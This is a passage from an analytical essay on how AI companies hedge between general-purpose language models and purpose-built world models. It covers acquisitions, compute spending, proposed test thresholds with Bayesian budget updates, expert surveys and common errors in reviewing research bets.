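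The sale is also a hedge for World Labs' owners, who are exchanging shares in a company that depends on world models for shares in one that sells chips for every kind of AI. Li still seems confident in world models. In announcing the deal, Li said that language alone isn't enough for developing models, and that AI without dedicated hardware remains trapped in the digital world. Li will become AMD's chief scientist when the deal closes, which the companies expect by the end of 2026 if regulators approve.

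Other buyers want a world model as a tool. The Indian Express, citing TechCrunch, reports that the electric car maker Rivian bought the start-up Third Dimension to simulate self-driving tests in-house, and that Amazon was in talks to buy Decart, a world-model developer. Rivian can judge its purchase by how many road tests the simulations replace.

### Concentrating on language and code

Claude can read images, but Anthropic's products work mainly with text and code. Anthropic has not announced a purpose-built world model and does not appear to have taken a public position on whether AI needs one. It might think, for example, that Claude's implicit world model is good enough, that robots can wait until AI does more of the research, or that it can buy a world model from someone else if it needs one.

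In an experiment Anthropic published in November 2025, employees with no robotics background tried to program a robot dog to fetch a ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, while the team without it completed six, and Claude's team was about twice as fast on the tasks both finished. With only one team on each side, the experiment is weak evidence of how much Claude helps. But experiments like this are a cheap way for a lab that has concentrated its bets to keep track of a field it hasn't entered.

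Anthropic's main bet has gone well. Second Thoughts attributes most of the current progress in AI to general-purpose models and the tools that let them carry out long tasks, such as Claude Code, and considers Anthropic and OpenAI the two leading companies. Anthropic's products do their work on computers, so it has little immediate use for a simulator of physical objects such as wet plates. The theory in the previous section also supports concentrating on the main bet while its expected returns are still rising.

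Anthropic's success alone doesn't prove that concentrating on one approach is a good policy. If language models had stalled in 2024, the same strategy would now look reckless, and people would probably be praising Google for its breadth. Concentration also means that Anthropic will start late if it ever needs its own world model. Google's investment in Anthropic may make it easier for Anthropic to rent Genie, but Google could prefer to keep its best simulator for itself.

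### What the labs' chips are doing

The best evidence of a lab's priorities would be a record of how it uses its computing power. Outsiders have good estimates of total spending on computing but poor estimates of how it is divided among uses. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. These figures include the computing used to serve customers as well as research.

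The most detailed public estimate of how a lab splits its spending on computing covers OpenAI. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Less than half of that $5 billion went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, smaller runs that tested ideas before larger runs, and unreleased models.

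That estimate doesn't show how much labs hedge, because exploratory work can also serve the main bet. For example, before a lab trains its next language model, it may train hundreds of smaller ones to choose the data and settings. A lab could use four-fifths of its research computing for experiments and none for world models. The estimate is also two years old and predates the growth in reinforcement learning and in the use of AI agents for research, both of which may have changed the split.

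Better figures would require disclosure. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job that runs on its chips, including the chip-hours, the type of work and the model involved, and publish the totals. Their aim is to verify promises to slow down AI development, and they argue that careful auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to cheat. In one of their hypothetical examples, a company uses 66 per cent of its computing power to make its models more capable.

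Their scheme would help only a little in working out how a company has hedged, because its main published category would combine world models with every other kind of capability research. An auditor with access to the full log could separate out the world-model work if the company labelled its jobs honestly. Even then, someone would have to decide how to classify a run that trains Gemini partly on video.

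Budget shares can also mislead when the budgets are this large. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, and 2.6 per cent of that would match everything AMI Labs raised in March. A research direction that gets a tiny share of a large lab's budget may therefore have more chips than a start-up that works on nothing else, and an outsider who sees only the percentage could wrongly conclude that the lab isn't serious about it.

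### What each arrangement costs and keeps

The two chipmakers in the table are betting mainly on selling chips for general-purpose models, while the other companies are betting mainly on developing such models.

| Company | Form of the bet | Known cost | What it keeps if the main bet fails | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Both directions in one lab | Not public | Genie, the team behind it and Waymo as a user | Still running |
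| OpenAI | Separate teams, later folded in | Not public, apart from the loss of Disney's planned $1 billion | Robotics researchers, hardware and its rights to Sora | For Sora, a shortage of chips; for the robotics team, Astra's results and pressure on costs |
| Meta | Work continues at a separate company | The departure of LeCun and some colleagues | Published research, code and perhaps a partnership | LeCun left in November 2025 |
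| Nvidia | Stakes in both directions, plus its own models | Part of AMI Labs' $1.03 billion, and up to $10 billion for Anthropic | Cosmos, and chip sales to world-model developers | Still running |
| AMD | Buying a developer | $8.2 billion in shares | World Labs' researchers and models | Not yet complete |
| Anthropic | Concentration | No direct cost, but a late start if it needs a world model | The option to rent or adapt someone else's | It never started a second direction |

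Only OpenAI's robotics team closed partly because of a technical result. OpenAI closed its Sora product because it wanted the chips for other things, and LeCun left Meta because he disagreed with its strategy. Neither event shows that the technology failed. A lab that wants to keep its hedge until the evidence is clear therefore has to protect it from shortages elsewhere in the company and make sure it doesn't depend on one person.

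Google has hedged the longest, but that may be due more to its wealth than to how it organised the work. A lab that can't afford to fund both lines of research when money is short should be careful about copying Google. It might do better to buy a small stake in a start-up, which wouldn't compete with the lab's main product for chips.

### Hedging and marketing

A world model can be both a hedge and marketing that brings in customers, investors or attention now. A company has no reason to separate the two purposes in its announcements. In its post *Project Genie*, Google says it developed Genie 3 to support its mission of building human-level AI, and also offers the model to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan.

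Google DeepMind's presentation of Genie 4 shows a stained-glass landscape, a race between dragons and a salon full of porcelain animals. It also includes a robotics experiment, but gives no measurements of whether a robot trained in Genie 4 does better in the real world. Judging by the presentation alone, Genie 4 looks more like entertainment than a hedge. Waymo's use of Genie 4's predecessor is better evidence of practical value, because engineers who test cars have little use for a simulator that only looks impressive.

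Sora shows that a company's actions after a product loses its appeal can be more informative than the launch. When OpenAI closed the app in March, it kept the research team working on simulation for robots. It could have dismissed or reassigned the team if Sora had been only marketing, so keeping it suggests that OpenAI took the hedge seriously at the time. That makes the company's change of mind in November stronger evidence about Astra.

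Companies can also use the loose label "world model" to attract money. An investor who wants a hedge against language models needs a company whose technology would still work if language models stopped improving. A start-up that steers its simulator with someone else's language model may not provide that hedge.

### A diverse field of concentrated companies

A field can be diverse even if most of its companies make only one bet. Anthropic concentrates on language and code, AMI Labs on latent world models, and Wayve on driving. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* also lists the video start-up Runway and the Chinese company Alibaba as world-model developers. If one of the other companies succeeds where language models fail, society will have another route to more capable AI, though Anthropic's shareholders may not benefit from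 it.

Funding is concentrated in fewer companies than the number of names in the field suggests. AMI Labs and World Labs, two of the best-funded start-ups working on world models, have each raised about $1 billion. Their combined funding would have covered Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for less than three weeks of the third quarter. Second Thoughts notes that hundreds of AI start-ups have raised $100 million or more, but only five companies have been able to spend the billions it takes to develop a leading general-purpose model. If world models eventually need training runs of that size, few of today's specialists could pay for them without a wealthy parent company.

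The separate bets also share some risks, because the same investors and chip suppliers support both routes. AMI Labs has nothing to sell yet, so if a fall in AI shares made investors cautious, it could run short of money. That would close the second route even if the research was going well.

Takeovers could reduce the variety further. World Labs chose its own research problems as an independent company, but as part of AMD it will also have to help design chips. AMD might speed up the work of Li's team by giving it more computing power than it could have bought. But AMD might also move the team to whatever sells the most chips, which is currently general-purpose models. Anyone who relies on the field's diversity instead of paying for a hedge should check who owns the alternative, how long its money will last, and whether its owner would let a competitor use it.

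## Deciding when to raise, cut or end the bet

Outsiders can't tell whether Astra's results or cost pressure did more to end OpenAI's separate robotics team. People inside a lab can have the same trouble with their own decisions unless they recorded beforehand which results would change the budget.

### What to write down before the results arrive

The lab can write a one-page review plan that lists, for each test, the result that would raise the budget for world models, the result that would cut it, the new budget in each case, the deadline and the names of the judges. A result between those two doesn't change the budget. The plan also lists events that would bring the review forward, such as a competitor building a robot that can load a dishwasher. If none of these events happens, the team keeps its chips and staff until the deadline.

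The person who chose the project shouldn't decide whether it continues. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw had business students divide a company's research money between divisions. When a division had done badly, students who had picked it gave it more new money than students who had inherited the choice. The money was imaginary, and a director who has defended world models for two years has more to lose. The head of the language-model team shouldn't decide either, because that team would probably get the chips if the project were cut. A lab could instead ask engineers from neither team and an outside roboticist to judge the results. In robot trials, the staff who reset the table between runs shouldn't know which policy is being tested.

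One failed test shouldn't end the bet. Suppose a lab runs five independent tests, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing through bad luck even if the direction is sound. If the lab stops after any failure, it has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of abandoning a sound direction. If it stops only after two failures, the chance falls to 8 per cent. A sensible rule is to cut the budget after one failure and end the bet after two.

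### Five tests for a robot lab

The thresholds below are proposals for a lab that wants a table-clearing robot. Another lab should set its own based on how much it would value success.

| Test | Claim it bears on | Raise the budget if | Cut it if | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes: the same network, trained with and without video prediction on the same recordings, clears tables in 20 unfamiliar homes | Efficiency | Video prediction halves the number of demonstrations the network needs | It saves less than a tenth of them | End of 2027 |
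| Dishes: a general-purpose model clears the same tables without a purpose-built world model | Construction | It succeeds less than half the time, while a person steering the same robot succeeds 90% of the time | It succeeds 90% of the time and takes at most twice as long as that person | End of 2028 |
| Practice: a policy trains in a generated world and then works on a real robot | Efficiency | It gains at least 10 points more than a policy that trained in a conventional simulator for the same money | It gains no more than that policy | End of 2027 |
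| Video: two copies of a language model, one with extra video training, learn from the same recordings to predict failed grasps | Sensory-data | The copy with video makes at least a quarter fewer mistakes | It makes less than 5% fewer | Mid-2027 |
| Scale: a world model trains on three amounts of video, each ten times the last, and plans for a real robot | None of the four | Each increase cuts the robot's failures by at least a quarter | The last increase cuts them by less than 5% | End of 2028 |

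A general-purpose model might fail the dishes test only because the robot's hands can't grip a wet plate, so the test also has a person try the task using the same cameras and hands. If the person succeeds where the model fails, the hands are good enough and the problem is in the control. That wouldn't prove that a world model would help, but a hedge is worth more when the main bet is doing badly.

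In the practice test, only the score on the real robot counts, because the policy may have learned the generated world's mistakes. A report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) raises the possibility that simulated agents are "doomed to succeed".

A good result in the video test is a reason to buy video, but the lab could train a general-purpose model on that video without building a separate predictor. The scale test gives evidence about whether world models can work, but not about whether robots need them. No test covers the containment claim, because the lab would spend the same amount whether or not the claim was true.

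Detecting a small difference between two policies takes many trials. A lab needs about 400 trials of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 10-point difference near a 50 per cent success rate, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The 800 trials would cost about $4,000 at the prices assumed earlier, plus the cost of moving the robot. Running each policy 20 times in each of 20 homes is much more informative than running it 400 times in one kitchen.

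A lab that is waiting for AI to do the research should test whether AI can do it, too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the possibility that current architectures can neither reach human-level AI nor invent the architectures that would. The lab could give an AI system six months of computing time to improve a small world model, and stop waiting if none of the system's changes leads to better results on a real robot.

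### From a test result to a new budget

Suppose the lab starts with a 50 per cent probability that household robots need a purpose-built world model. A general-purpose model then beats specialised policies in simulation, as Astra did. The lab had judged this result 20 per cent likely if the claim is true and 60 per cent likely if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

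But a simulation can pause while the model thinks, and its plates may be easier to grip than real ones. A general-purpose model might therefore win there even if real homes do require a world model. If the lab raises the 20 per cent to 40 for this reason, the answer is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40

The lab should choose which pair of likelihoods to use before it sees the result, because afterwards each side will prefer the pair that supports its view. It can check its choice by working out what the opposite result would have meant. With the original likelihoods, a loss for the general-purpose model would have raised the probability from 50 to 67 per cent. If the lab would have dismissed a loss because the test was only a simulation, it can't treat a win as strong evidence.

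The lab also shouldn't count the same evidence twice. If a second benchmark is independent and the original likelihoods apply, a win on it would lower the probability from 25 to 10 per cent. But if both simulators make plates too easy to grip, the second win is much weaker evidence.

The dishes test could move the estimate further. Suppose a general-purpose model has a 40 per cent chance of passing by the deadline if the claim is false, and a 2 per cent chance if it is true, to allow for errors in the test. A pass would lower the claim's probability from 50 to 5 per cent, but a failure would raise it only to 62 per cent, because the model might need more time even if the claim is false.

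The budget formula uses the chance that world models will work, so these probabilities can't go straight into it. A world model might work well for robots even if they don't need one. Suppose the lab also becomes more pessimistic about the technology and halves its estimate of world models' chance of success from 0.3 to 0.15, while keeping 0.7 for general-purpose models. The best share of the budget for world models then falls only from about a third to about a quarter. If the lab kept its budget unchanged, its overall chance of success would be about 0.3 percentage points below the best attainable. The best share reaches zero only when the chance for world models falls to about 0.015.

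Set-up costs make the decision much more sensitive. If a world-model team must spend a quarter of the lab's budget before it can achieve anything, the same halving cuts the best share from 46 per cent to zero. But if a lab with the same beliefs has already bought the robots and recordings, its best share is still about a quarter, because it doesn't have to buy them again.

### What experts expect from current methods

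Most expert surveys are a poor source for the starting probability because they measure opinion on whether current methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). A respondent could answer no because they think AI lacks continual learning, without believing that it needs a world model.

Fortune (2025) reports that over three-quarters of respondents to the AAAI survey thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. According to The Decoder, the survey had 475 participants, of whom 67 per cent were academics and 53 per cent were in North America. But participants chose which themes to answer, and only 31 per cent answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and 36 per cent those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the AGI question drew a similar share, the three-quarters figure comes from about 150 to 170 people. The question's wording is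 also vague, because people can disagree about whether training a language model to use tools through reinforcement learning counts as "scaling up current approaches".

A smaller survey from October 2026 found opinion more divided. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers. Of these, 52.4 per cent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 per cent thought they might be. More respondents (22.3 per cent) said AGI already existed than said current methods were enough to build it. The margin of error is about 10 points even if the sample was random. The survey defined AGI only in terms of intellectual tasks, so the answers have little bearing on physical tasks.

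The wording of a survey question can matter more than the sample size. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 replies. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. About 10 per cent of those invited replied, and staff at the leading labs were probably under-represented.

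AI progress can also outpace forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, under a definition that again left out physical work. The median expert also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80 per cent reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

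Some forecasts about robots don't help decide between LeCun and his critics. On Metaculus, 112 forecasters put the chance at 74 per cent that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*). Both sides could expect that robot, since it might run on a world-action model or on a successor to Astra.

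Experts have a mixed record at picking research directions. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and respondents could choose several. The results, available online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), show that 47.9 per cent chose cognitive science, 39.6 per cent artificial neural networks and 35.5 per cent large datasets. Neural networks are now the basis of all leading models. A lab that had divided its budget by these votes would have funded neural networks, but not enough.

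Prominent researchers also disagree about whether scaling will keep working. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that it will stop working soon. The article also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks the age of scaling ended in 2025 and that AI has returned to an age of research. A lab can plan for a stall without deciding who is right, for example by bringing its review forward if two successive general-purpose models fail to improve on the lab's own robot tasks.

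### How reviews go wrong

A successful demonstration doesn't show how often a policy succeeds. If a policy succeeds one time in five, a team that films ten attempts has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one good video. A presentation that includes the video but not the number of attempts is a warning sign. Outsiders also read too much into demonstrations. Transformer reports that when Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s, the New York Times expected its successors to walk, talk and be conscious.

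A team can also redefine "world model" so broadly that the bet can't fail. Suppose a lab funds a video predictor for robots, and then an ordinary language model learns to clear the table. The team might argue that the language model must contain a world model, so the bet has succeeded. That argument replaces the construction claim with the containment claim, which was never a reason to fund the predictor. The term is easy to redefine. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as saying that the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks. The Associated Press reports that Li calls it overloaded and LeCun calls it a buzzword.

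LeCun's forecast has a deadline but no clear threshold. Tech Brew (2025) quotes him as saying that world models would be the dominant AI architecture within three to five years, and that nobody in their right mind would then use language models "of the type that we have today". By 2030 almost any language model will differ from those of 2025. If the leading model is a Gemini trained partly to predict video, both sides could claim to have been right. To prevent this, a lab can state in its plan that a model counts as a world model only if it was trained as a predictor and a robot uses it for planning or training.

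Sunk-cost reasoning is easiest to recognise when a team asks for more money. A team that has missed its threshold may point to the $80 million it has spent, or ask for another year without predicting what will be different by then. The lab can't recover the $80 million, so the amount spent shouldn't affect the decision, but the robots and recordings it paid for should, because they make the next stage cheaper. A lab that ignores them may stop a project that is now worth finishing.

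The opposite mistake is to cut a direction just before it matures. By 1971, according to Transformer, hand-coded rules had displaced neural networks in AI research, and decades later neural networks took over the field. Nobody could have expected a company to wait that long, and many abandoned ideas stay abandoned for good reason. A lab can reduce the risk of cutting too early by judging the trend in results as well as their current level. If a robot's failure rate has fallen from 80 per cent to 40 to 20 in successive years, the work is probably worth another year even if the product needs a rate of 10 per cent. If the rate has stayed at 40 per cent for three years, a new deadline won't help unless the team changes its method.

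Secrecy makes all these errors harder to catch. According to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*, Mike Rabbat of AMI Labs told a conference that the company would talk about its work when it was ready, and later said it had no plans to announce products or dates. Even Physicl, which supplies data to world-model developers, doesn't know which projects its data is for, so it can't easily make the data more useful.

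A world-model company's silence about its results can be weak evidence of failure, because the company also has a reason to hide success: a visible market would attract larger rivals. Suppose an outsider thinks good and bad results are equally likely. If the company would keep quiet 40 per cent of the time with good results and 80 per cent with bad ones, silence lowers the probability of good results from 50 to 33 per cent. If it would keep quiet 90 per cent of the time with good results and 95 per cent with bad ones, silence lowers the probability only to 49 per cent. Investors or customers can often get better evidence by asking to run the model on their own recordings, including those in which a robot fails at its task.
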